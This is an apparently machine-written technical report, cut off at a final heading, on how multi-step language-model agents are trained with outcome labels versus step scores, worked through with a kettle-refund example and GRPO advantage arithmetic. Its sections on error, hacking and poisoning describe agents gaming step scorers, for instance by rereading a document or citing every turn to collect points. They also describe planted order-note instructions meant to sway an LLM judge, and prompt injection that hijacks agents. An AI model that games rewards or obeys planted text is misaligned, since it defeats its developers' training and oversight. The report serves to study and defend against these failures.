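# Trajectory-level feedback versus pass-or-fail rewards in training multi-step agents, and how each can be manipulated

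## How a multi-step agent learns from rewards

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal by acting as well as writing. It searches a database, runs code or calls a company's software, then reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers train many such agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

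The reward can be a single pass-or-fail mark at the end of the attempt or a separate score for each action along the way. Scoring each action gives more information about which actions helped, but it requires a scorer, often a second model or a set of hand-written rules, and each additional scorer is another possible source of wrong scores. The scorer may be mistaken, the agent may find behaviour that scores well but accomplishes nothing, or someone outside the project may tamper with the scores.

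### A refund in four steps

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to take back a $40 kettle. An agent that handles the request well takes four steps: it reads the shop's refund policy, verifies the customer's identity, issues the refund and confirms it to the customer.

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that chooses the next action from the observations so far. In this report, "policy" on its own always means the model, and the shop's document is always called the "refund policy". A *step* is one action of the agent, such as a tool call, with the text around it. Many papers call this a turn. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a turn into a passage of reasoning, an action and the observation that the environment returns. A *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt, with observations, actions and tool results in order. A trajectory that the training algorithm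 samples from the policy is also called a *rollout*.

An *outcome label* is a single value for the whole attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses such labels to test customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and uses tools to read and change the shop's records. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent gets a 1 only if the one change it makes to the records is the return of that bottle, refunded to the right credit card, and its messages contain two dollar amounts the customer wanted to know. Its phrasing and the records it looks up do not affect the label. This works because the benchmark's designers wrote each task so that the shop's rules and the customer's wishes allow exactly one correct final state of the database.

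*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), which tests agents on the later τ²-Bench, allows up to 30 turns of conversation per attempt and still judges success by whether the final state satisfies the customer's request.

A *step score* is a value for one step. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) uses both outcome labels and step scores to train a tool-using agent. Its outcome label is 1 when the output has the right format and the environment confirms that the agent completed the task. Its step score is 1 only when a tool call matches a reference call exactly, including every parameter. Step scores can also come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to assign them, or from an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade an attempt or a step.

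### From four rollouts to an update

Now let the training algorithm sample four rollouts of the kettle request from the same policy.

| Rollout | Step 1: refund policy | Step 2: authentication | Step 3: refund | Step 4: confirmation | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reads it | right customer | $40 to the customer's card | confirms $40 | 1 |
| B | reads it | right customer | $14 to the customer's card | confirms $14 | 0 |
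| C | reads it | right customer | $40 in store credit | confirms store credit | 0 |
| D | reads the delivery rules instead | another customer of the same name | refunds that customer's order | confirms a refund | 0 |

Only A passes. To learn from these labels, the algorithm needs something to compare them with, because a reward of 1 means much more on a task that the policy almost never solves than on one it always solves. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources because it drops the second network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why* that this comparison also cancels out the task's difficulty, since every rollout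 in the group faced the same task.

The result of the comparison is the *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the mean reward of the group, and s is the sample standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. For the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25. A's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and the other three are 0.25 below it. The squares of these four differences add up to 0.75. Dividing by three, one less than the number of rollouts, gives 0.25, and the square root of that is s = 0.5. So A has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.5 = +1.5, and B, C and D each have an advantage of −0.25 / 0.5 = −0.5.

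Other papers may report slightly different numbers for the same case. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which standard deviation it divides by. A course by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, uses the sample version in a worked example, where four correct answers out of eight give a deviation of 0.53. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the deviation by dividing by the full number of rollouts, which would give A about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25. In every version, the signs are the same and A counts three times as much as each failure.

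The sign sets the direction of the update. The algorithm raises the probability that the policy will again write each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote in rollout A in the same place, and lowers that probability for each token it wrote in B, C and D. The record also contains text returned by tools, but the update does not train on it because the policy did not write it. To keep any single round from changing the policy too much, the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability at sampling time. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically about 20% either side of 1, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. Training usually also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from the model it started with.

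All four steps of A therefore get +1.5, and all four steps of B get −0.5. But B's first two steps, reading the refund policy and authenticating the right customer, were correct. B went wrong at the third step by entering the wrong amount, and the update discourages the correct steps along with the mistake. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is the problem of *credit assignment*, and *VeriGate* (2026) describes GRPO with an outcome label as having "no explicit mechanism for step-level credit assignment".

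The group as a whole still provides some information about individual steps. Authenticating the right customer occurs in A, B and C, so it receives a total of +1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5 (ignoring differences in length), while D's authentication of the wrong customer receives −0.5. Over many groups, good steps should receive higher totals than bad ones because they occur more often in successes. The signal is noisy, though, and gets noisier in longer trajectories because one label covers more steps.

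It also needs at least one success. If A had failed too, every reward would have equaled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the four attempts. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens early in training with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks. 96.5% of rollouts failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Human annotators and an LLM judge then reviewed the failed attempts and found that 72.2% of the actions still carried a useful signal, such as valid execution or measurable progress on the task. A stronger model would fail less often, so the first two figures describe a hard case rather than agent training in general. The third figure makes step scores attractive, because they can use information that is lost when only the outcome is scored.

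### From mathematics to tools

Researchers first compared outcome and process feedback on mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 trained process reward models on solutions whose individual steps people had marked, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Process feedback has since been applied to agents that use tools. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), for example, a process reward model judges each turn by what the environment returned afterwards, and the training algorithm adds the average of several such judgments to the outcome. The change matters for both learning and manipulation because a tool call, unlike a line of algebra, changes something outside the model and often brings back text that neither the model nor its developer wrote.

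Researchers use the term "trajectory-level" inconsistently. "Trajectory-level reward" usually means one score for the whole attempt. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) contrasts "trajectory-level outcome-based rewards" with step-level ones, and Zhang and colleagues use "trajectory-level supervision" for a single outcome spread over all actions. *DynSTEER* (2026), a paper on testing agents, uses "trajectory evaluation" in nearly the opposite sense, for examining the decisions and tool calls in the middle of a run. Here, *trajectory-level feedback* means feedback that covers the steps along a trajectory, which is close to *DynSTEER*'s usage, and *outcome label* means the single value for a whole attempt.

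Some designs fall in between. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, has a PRM grade the finished attempt against a weighted list of criteria, including how well the agent located the fault and checked its repair. The PRM gives the whole attempt one score between 0 and 1. Unlike a pass-or-fail label, this score can distinguish a failed attempt that came close from one that made little progress. However, the learner still cannot tell from it which steps were good and which were bad.

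### Error, hacking and poisoning

How finely feedback divides an attempt doesn't determine how far its source can be trusted. Step scores often come from models and outcome labels often come from programs, but *Klear-AgentForge* grades single tool calls with a fixed rule, and Yin and colleagues use an LLM judge to decide whether the final answer is right when they test their agents on search questions. Either kind of feedback can mislead the learner in three different ways.

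*Scorer error* is a mistake that the scorer makes by itself. Yao and colleagues acknowledge one in their benchmark. An agent can issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement, which breaks the shop's rules, and still receive a 1 because the final database is the same either way. Scorers that rate individual steps also make mistakes. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* warns that most current reward models are poorly calibrated and score some intermediate steps too generously. Such a mistake can do harm even if nobody exploits it, because the update reinforces whatever the scorer overrated.

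*Reward hacking* occurs when the policy learns to obtain high reward from the scorer without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a step scorer gives the refund agent a point each time it consults the refund policy. A policy that opens the document ten times collects ten points, so training will favour it over one that reads the document once and then processes the refund. Yin and colleagues saw a similar danger in their own method, where turns can receive extra credit if the policy later cites them as important. The policy could simply cite every turn. They therefore compare citations across successful and failed rollouts and withdraw the bonus from turns that both kinds cite.

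In *feedback poisoning*, someone other than the developer tries to change what the policy learns by altering the labels, the scores or the material they are based on. Examples include a contractor who marks wrong refunds as correct, and a customer who writes a sentence in an order note hoping that an LLM judge will treat it as an instruction to give full marks. *AgentDrift* (2026) studies a related threat, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a record field to hijack an agent while it is working. This attack targets the agent's next action rather than its training, but both attacks can use the same entry point, because a judge that grades the full trajectory also reads the email.

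The same weakness can lead to scorer error, reward hacking and poisoning. A judge that accepts any confident statement as true will sometimes overrate an honest but mistaken message. A policy under training may learn to write confident messages, and an outsider may plant one. The three problems need separate names because they require different evidence and remedies. People can find scorer error by checking a sample of scores from a policy that is no longer changing. Reward hacking develops during training, typically as a reward that keeps rising while the quality of the work does not. To find poisoning, a developer has to ask who could write to the data. Checking the scorer's average accuracy may not reveal poisoning if the attacker changed only a few cases.

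*Attack surface* means all the places where the policy or an outsider can alter the feedback that reaches the learner without a matching change in the quality of the work, so it covers both reward hacking and poisoning. *AgentDrift* uses the term more narrowly, for the observations that an agent reads but did not write. In the kettle example, the attack surface of an outcome label includes the final database, the record of the correct result and the program that compares the two. If an LLM judge also scores each of the four steps, the attack surface also includes the judge, its instructions and all the text it reads, some of which the customer wrote.

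## Where outcome labels and step scores come from

Outcome labels and step scores can come from programs, people or language models. These sources differ in cost, in the material they read and in who can change that material.

### Scoring a finished attempt

Programs produce the cheapest outcome labels. In software repair, the program is usually a test suite that runs the agent's final code and returns 1 if every test passes. Once someone has written the tests, each label takes only computing time. The label depends on the tests as well as the agent's code, and an agent that can edit the whole repository may be able to edit the tests too.

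A final-state check compares records instead of running code, as in Yao and colleagues' customer-service benchmark. The result can also reflect partial success. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. Zhang and colleagues report both a score that gives credit for meeting part of the request and a success rate that counts only complete matches. The task's designers specify the correct result, and anyone who can write to the records can influence the comparison. Normally only the policy can write to them in a test environment, but in a working shop customers, staff and other software can too.

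These checks need a correct result recorded in advance. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limit of rule-based rewards and adds that many of them arrive only at the end of an attempt.

Written answers are also difficult to check because a correct answer can be worded in different ways. In their search experiments, Zhang and colleagues accept an answer only if it exactly matches a recorded one after normalization, so a correct paraphrase can count as a failure. An LLM judge can accept the paraphrase. It takes the question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, usually returns 1 or 0, and requires one model call per attempt. But the policy can influence the judge's verdict through wording as well as content.

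### Scoring each step

The most direct way to get step scores is to have people read trajectories and mark each step. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) consider such labels reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Annotators also need to know whether they are marking a step's correctness or its value, a distinction made by Liu, Xu and colleagues. A step's value is the chance that the attempt will succeed from there. Suppose the refund agent mistypes an order number, gets an error and then enters the right one. The mistyped step was incorrect, but it barely lowered the chance of success.

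Monte Carlo estimation can score the steps of a solution without human annotators. Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) applied it to mathematics problems. The algorithm stops a solution after a step, samples several continuations from that point, and scores the step by the share that reach the correct answer.

In rollout B of the kettle request, the algorithm might run eight continuations after the authentication step. If six end with the right refund, the step scores 6/8 = 0.75. The algorithm then runs eight more after the $14 refund. If the shop's software cannot reverse a refund, all eight fail and the score drops to 0, which locates the mistake exactly. If the software allows corrections, three of the eight might repair the amount, and the mistaken refund would score 0.375. Fan and colleagues object to the method because an attempt can still reach a correct answer after an incorrect step.

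The continuations also take a lot of computation. With eight per step, the first three steps of one rollout require 24 more partial attempts. In mathematics a continuation is only more text, but an agent's continuation also needs a copy of the database, website or file system as it was after that step.

ProcessBench gives some idea of how good the resulting labels are. It tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. Fan and colleagues list a score of 28.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd data, and 56.5 for the same base model trained on PRM800K, a set of human step labels. The gap is much larger on the hardest competition problems (7.7 against 44.3) than on grade-school problems (62.5 against 68.2). The two training sets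 contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. SCAN, a newer method that removes noise from Monte Carlo labels, reached 61.7 with a 4-billion-parameter model. Fan and colleagues got 63.8 from the same model just by prompting it as a judge.

That comparison helps explain the appeal of LLM judges, which need no step labels. But they need a model call for each step or trajectory they grade, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that the judges' verdicts can be noisy and inconsistent across domains.

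In TRCA, a method from Zhang and colleagues, an LLM writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for each type of task before training begins, which avoids calls to a judge during training. The training system then checks the change each action causes against three categories of rubric items. Evidence items describe information the task requires, Execution items describe operations the agent has to complete, and Invalidity items describe malformed or impossible actions.

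Each category has a fixed budget of points, divided equally among its items. A *foundational* reward adds up the items that a step satisfies, with Invalidity items counting as negative. A *breakthrough* reward counts only Evidence and Execution items that no earlier step in the attempt has satisfied. In the main experiments the two combine as

step score = 0.2 × foundational + 0.8 × breakthrough.

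Suppose the Evidence category for refunds has a budget of 1 and two items: finding the refund rules and finding the price paid. When the agent first reads the refund policy, the foundational reward, the breakthrough reward and the step score are all 0.5. If it rereads the policy, the foundational reward is still 0.5 but the breakthrough reward is 0, so the step score is 0.1. The agent is still rewarded for rereading, but only a fifth as much. The rubric's author decides what counts as progress, and the text that tools return helps determine whether a step satisfies an item.

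Online process reward learning (OPRL), a method from Liu, Wang and colleagues, starts from pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. It needs neither a rubric nor a judge of individual steps. A rule-based check or a reward model, such as an LLM judge, can rank the trajectories. In WebShop, the better trajectories are those with some success. In SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment in which an agent pursues a private goal in conversation, the better trajectories have a goal-completion score above 6.

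A second language model, which serves as the PRM, trains on these pairs. Compared with the policy that produced the trajectories, it learns to give relatively more probability to the better one in each pair. The reward for the action aₜ at step t is then

rₜ = β · log [ π_PRM(aₜ) / π_old(aₜ) ]

where π_PRM(aₜ) and π_old(aₜ) are the probabilities of that action under the PRM and under the policy before the update, given the task and everything observed so far. The factor β, between 0 and 1, sets the scale. If the PRM makes the $40 refund 1.5 times as probable as the old policy does, the step earns 0.41β. If it makes the $14 refund half as probable, that step earns −0.69β. The method uses no step labels and no additional rollouts, but it does train a second model alongside the policy.

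Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that these rewards add up to a trajectory's underlying quality, apart from constants, if the rankings follow a standard model of preferences and the PRM fits them perfectly. However, many ways of dividing credit among the steps give the same total. An earlier method, ImplicitPRM, uses a similar log-ratio on single responses and located errors poorly, scoring 41.5 on ProcessBench when Fan and colleagues retrained it on about 197,000 outcome-labelled examples. That score is only indirect evidence about OPRL, which scores whole turns and keeps learning from the policy's newest trajectories. Anyone who can change the ranking of the trajectories can also change the step rewards.

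### Learning from what follows an action

*OpenClaw-RL* trains agents while people are using them and judges each turn by the response that follows it, which the paper calls the *next state*. For a personal assistant, the next state is the user's reply or a tool's result. For an agent working in a command-line terminal, it is the printed output and exit code, and for one operating a graphical interface, it is the changed screen. In software repair, it includes test verdicts and warnings from code checkers.

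The first product is an evaluative score. An LLM judge reads the action and the next state and votes +1, 0 or −1, and the majority decides if there are several votes. The judge is instructed to vote +1 if a tool returns a successful result or the user says thanks or moves on. It votes −1 if there is an error or the user asks to redo, change or repeat something, and 0 if the reaction is ambiguous.

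These rules would probably misplace the blame in rollout B. The judge for personal assistants reads only the agent's latest output and the next state. When the shop's software reports that it has refunded $14, the tool call looks successful, and step 3 gets +1. When the customer responds to the confirmation by saying that the kettle cost $40, step 4 gets the −1. Another version of the judge, for agents that solve mathematics problems with tools, also reads the task and the trajectory so far, so it might detect a wrong value earlier.

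The system also makes a hint from the correction in the customer's reply. The judge first decides whether the next state contains anything that could have improved the response. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Refund the full price that the customer paid." A reply such as "thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint.

To turn the hint into a training signal, the system adds it to the original prompt and runs the same model over the response it has already written. At each position, it compares the probabilities of the likeliest tokens with and without the hint. Training then favours tokens that the hint makes more probable and discourages those it makes less probable. Because a vague or mistaken hint can shift the probabilities sharply, the system generates three candidate hints and keeps the one that leaves the model's likeliest tokens closest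 to those it would predict without a hint, measured by overlap. It also caps the shift for each token. The final update adds the contributions of the score and the hint with equal weight.

In rollout B, the hint would make "$14" less likely in the confirmation message. It would not affect the refund call one step earlier, because a hint applies only to the response just before the reply.

*OpenClaw-RL* tested scores and hints together on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with three users simulated by a language model. A student disliked answers that looked machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and a teacher wanted friendly comments. All three shared one 4-billion-parameter policy, which trained after every 16 samples. The policy succeeded once its first response suited the user in three consecutive sessions, which took an average of 10.3 sessions with scores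 and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. The preferences were simple (the teaching assistant's test was a minimum of 100 tokens), so the experiment shows quick adaptation to style more than better work. The setup used eight graphics processors, two of them for the judge and the hint calculations. The paper warns that misleading corrections from users may poison the model.

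Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave out the hint writer and put the feedback itself into the prompt. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), accepts any feedback in text form. It may be a runtime error with the line number and the input that caused it, a failed test, a judge's written assessment or a successful attempt at the same task. The policy's model then rescores its original attempt with the feedback in the prompt. The advantage of the token yₜ is

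Aₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

where x is the task, f is the feedback and y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before the token. If a token had a probability of 0.5 originally and has 0.05 once the error message is in the prompt, its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A token whose probability stays the same gets 0. Under GRPO with an outcome label, both would have received the same advantage.

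In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a short function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The values are negative at the mistake and near zero elsewhere, even though the feedback contains no corrected code. The calculation takes little extra compute because the model rescores existing text instead of generating more.

SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues found a less consistent advantage on a tool-use task, where after five hours of training SDPO scored 68.5% to GRPO's 67.7% with one model, but 62.1% to GRPO's 65.0% with another. In that task, the model must produce the right tool call for a request. It receives no error messages, so SDPO used successful attempts as feedback. Neither experiment tests how well SDPO assigns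 credit over a long trajectory.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, in which the policy revises its attempt after a critique and is then trained to produce the better answer without the critique. This requires a second generation for each attempt. Song and colleagues tested it on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, where a critique can identify an error or suggest a repair with less effort than a complete demonstration would take. They note that users, compilers and unit tests already produce such text in large quantities.

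### How accurately judges find an agent's mistakes

A step score helps only if the judge can tell good steps from bad ones. Fan and colleagues measured this on AgentProcessBench, a collection of multi-turn agent trajectories covering question answering, general assistance, function calls and customer service. They used first-error accuracy, which is how often a judge correctly identifies where a trajectory first goes wrong.

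One study tested three small judges before and after training them with a method called TIPS. In TIPS, the judge reasons about a trajectory, labels each step and predicts whether the whole attempt succeeded. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right, and nobody supplies correct step labels. Checking the steps carefully should lead to better predictions, so training should reinforce careful checking.

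| Judge | All tasks, before | All tasks, after | Customer service, before | Customer service, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% | 43.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% | 46.8% | 49.2% |

Even after training, the judges found the first error in fewer than half of the cases on average. This test is strict, because a judge that misses the first error may still score many other steps correctly. Fan and colleagues also tested no large judges on agents. They did on mathematics, where GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 on ProcessBench without special training, so a stronger judge might do better on agents too. But the results for small judges are relevant to current practice, since *OpenClaw-RL* uses judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters in most of its experiments.

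Training helped much more in mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter thinking model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, but gained only 5.4 points on the agent trajectories. The two measures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to a looser connection between steps and outcomes in agent tasks. A wrong mathematical answer usually follows from an invalid line that the judge can find. An agent may fail because it omitted an action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, none of which has to show up as a clearly wrong step. If the refund agent never checks whether the return period has expired, for example, every action in its record may still look reasonable.

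They express the connection as a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Here Z is the judge's written reasoning, Y is the set of correct step labels, D is the outcome, and R is the model's internal representation of the trajectory before it starts to reason. I measures shared information, and H measures uncertainty. The bound is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, minus two terms. The first, H_b(Pₑ), depends on how often the judge predicts the outcome wrongly. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew every step label. This second term is small in mathematics but can be large for agents, and when it is large, a judge can predict outcomes well without learning much about individual steps.

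Something similar can happen in mathematics when the judge starts out weak. As a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. A developer who monitors only the judge's outcome accuracy would miss the decline.

### Who can influence the inputs

In the table below, "text suppliers" are the people whose writing reaches the agent through its tools or conversations, such as customers, website owners and the maintainers of other software.

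| Source | Input | Output | Who can influence the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Final code and tests | Pass or fail | Test authors; the policy |
| Final-state check | Final records and the correct result | Pass or fail, or partial credit | Task designers; the policy; anyone else who can write to the records |
| LLM judge with a reference answer | Question, reference and final answer | Usually 1 or 0 | Authors of the reference; the policy; text suppliers whom the answer quotes |
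| Human annotation | Trajectory and marking instructions | A label for each step | Authors of the instructions; the policy; text suppliers |
| Monte Carlo estimation | Continuations from a step and their outcome labels | Share of continuations that succeed | The policy that writes the continuations; anyone who can influence the outcome check |
| Rubric (TRCA) | Environment before and after an action; list of criteria | Positive or negative step score | The developer and the LLM that writes the criteria; the policy; text suppliers |
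| Implicit step rewards (OPRL) | Ranked pairs of trajectories | Log-ratio for each step | The policy; anyone who can influence the ranking |
| Next state (*OpenClaw-RL*) | Action and the reply, tool output or screen change that follows | +1, 0 or −1, and sometimes a hint | Users; text suppliers; the policy |
| Textual feedback (SDPO) | Original attempt and feedback text | A value for each token | Authors of tests and error messages; any judge that writes feedback; the policy; text suppliers whose words appear in the feedback |

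## How each kind of feedback changes the policy update

### One advantage for the whole attempt

With an outcome label, all steps of a rollout share one advantage, so B's correct authentication gets the same −0.5 as its mistaken refund. How far an attempt moves the policy depends on how rare success is in its group. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.47 and each failure gets −0.35. If four succeed, each success gets +0.94 and each failure −0.94. A lone success on a hard task therefore moves the policy a lot, and the update reinforces any poor steps in it as strongly as the good ones.

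Giving every step equal credit does more harm when some steps matter much more than others. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much steps differ for *ToolOPD* in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. They used a teacher model to estimate how much each turn contributed, and the top 20% of turns received 74.2% of the credit. But the estimates depended heavily on the outcome given to the teacher. When the researchers gave it the opposite outcome for the same trajectory, the credit for 55.2% of the turns changed substantially. The experiment is therefore better evidence that turns differ in importance than that a model can identify the important ones.

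An outcome label also needs contrast within the group. Suppose the policy solves a task with probability p, and the algorithm samples G independent rollouts. All of them pass with probability pᴳ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. In both cases every advantage is zero. The chance of a mixed group, from which the policy can learn, is therefore

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight rollouts and a success rate of 5%, the probability that all eight fail is 0.95⁸ = 0.66, and the probability that all eight succeed (pᴳ) is negligible, so about 34% of groups are mixed. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups are mixed, and a developer would need 69 rollouts per task to have an even chance of a mixed group. The formula treats success and failure symmetrically, so a policy that succeeds 95% of the time also learns from only 34% of its groups.

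An average success rate can make mixed groups seem more common than they are. If half the tasks are impossible for the policy and it solves the other half 10% of the time, its average is still 5%, but only 28% of its groups are mixed. Li and Shi (2026) note in *RLVP* that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail. This avoids empty updates, but the agent has already used time and tool calls on those rollouts.

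### Step credit from shared openings

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that an outcome label can give different credit to different steps when several rollouts start with the same text.

Suppose A and B wrote the same text up to and including authentication and got the same results from their tools. The update then acts twice on the same tokens in the same context, once with +1.5 and once with −0.5. The total is +1.0, or +0.5 per rollout, so the update encourages B's correct authentication even though B failed.

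A step scorer could have produced the same number. One of the two rollouts with this opening succeeded, so the opening's estimated chance of success is 0.5. This is a Monte Carlo estimate that uses the group's own rollouts as the continuations. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives +0.5.

The same calculation works for any number k of rollouts that share an opening, because the whole group has one mean and one standard deviation:

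sum of (rᵢ − r̄) / s over the k rollouts = k · (r̄ₖ − r̄) / s

where r̄ₖ is the mean reward of those k rollouts. Sullivan and Koller apply this to every shared stretch of text and conclude that GRPO with an outcome label performs exactly the same update as GRPO with a particular set of step scores.

Their proof assumes two things about the training algorithm. Every token in the group must have equal weight, whereas the original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. The algorithm must also make only one update per batch, so that the policy hasn't changed since sampling and the limit on large changes never takes effect. Even when both assumptions hold, the result matters only if rollouts share openings.

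Sullivan and Koller checked this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts lacked the shared openings that produce step scores, and none of 1,100 groups of 36 did. This condition is easy to meet, because two rollouts need to share only one more token with each other than with the rest of the group. However, the shared portion grew considerably during training as the policy's answers became more alike. In agent tasks, rollouts would also need identical tool results, since the probability of each token depends on everything before it.

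Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO may not need to be adapted to explicit scores, because it already has these built-in ones. This is plausible for tasks that the policy sometimes solves. But if every rollout fails, the mean reward is zero for every opening and for the whole group, so the built-in scores don't help. They also don't distinguish between tokens after the texts diverge, so once B departs from A, all its remaining tokens get −0.5, whether or not they contributed to the mistake.

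The paper also describes a weakness. Suppose six rollouts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The mean reward after that opening is 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the group, so its advantage is −0.22. The update counts this three times and makes the opening of the best rollout less likely. Sullivan and Koller's remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. (Here λ stands for a set of rollouts, not for the process-reward weight.)

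They trained two small models with and without the change, each under two settings, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. λ-GRPO scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Some of the tests were small, with standard errors of up to nine percentage points, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single result. The original weighting also has an advantage. If attempts with a certain opening usually do worse than average, making that opening less likely raises the average reward. λ-GRPO gives up some of this gain to further explore openings that occasionally lead to excellent results.

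### Adding step scores to the outcome

Explicit step scores can supply information that the outcome labels lack. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) combine the two in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, where they train an agent to edit film trailers. An LLM judge scores each turn three times, based on the history and the tool's response, and the algorithm averages the valid scores. The advantage of step t in rollout i is

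Aᵢₜ = Aᵢ + λ · (xᵢₜ − x̄ₜ) / sₜ

where Aᵢ is the outcome advantage and xᵢₜ is the step's average score. The mean x̄ₜ and the sample standard deviation sₜ come from the scores of all rollouts of the task at the same step number. The process-reward weight λ is 0.5 in their main setting. All tokens of a step get the same advantage, but different steps can get different ones.

In the kettle request, suppose the judge gives authentication a 1 only if the agent checks both the order number and the customer's name. A and B checked both. C and D searched by name alone. C happened to find the right customer, while D found someone else with the same name. The scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.577, so they normalise to +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 and −0.87.

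| Rollout | Outcome advantage | Authentication score | Normalised score × 0.5 | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | 1 | +0.43 | +1.93 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | +0.43 | −0.07 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.93 |
| D | −0.5 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.93 |

B's careful authentication rises from −0.5 to −0.07, so the update now barely discourages it. The update would encourage it only if λ exceeded 0.577. The name-only searches fall to −0.93. The outcome label could not have discouraged C's searches, because its careless method caused no harm this time.

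If A had failed too, the outcome advantages would all be zero, but the step scores would still give +0.43 to the authentication steps of A and B and −0.43 to those of C and D. The policy would learn to check order numbers even though no attempt in the group produced the right refund.

Normalisation removes the size of the differences between scores. If the judge had given 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, the normalised values would have been practically the same, so a judge's slight preference can affect the policy as much as a strong one. If all four scores are equal, the step term is zero.

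Comparing steps by number also assumes that steps with the same number serve similar purposes. If A first asks the customer a question, it authenticates at step 3, and the algorithm compares its authentication with the other agents' refunds. Another method, GiGPO, groups steps at which the agents saw the same observation, wherever those steps occurred. It then compares the rewards that followed each step, without using a judge.

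Two agents can have the same observation but different histories. For example, both may be looking at the same order page when only one has verified the customer. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a source of error in GiGPO's step comparisons and considers how much weight those comparisons should have. It combines them with the outcome advantage, using weights that add up to 1.

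In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 85.9% of tasks with outcome credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone and 93.1% with the two weighted equally. Weighting step credit more heavily when the policy's response had been improbable raised success to 96.9%. Shuffling these variable weights among the steps of each trajectory lowered it to 88.5%. The experimenters picked the best checkpoint using the same evaluation tasks and reported variation between evaluations rather than between training runs, so the smaller differences may partly reflect chance. The equal mixture's advantage over either kind of credit alone is larger and fits the kettle example, where each kind contains information that the other lacks.

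### Combining the scores before or after normalisation

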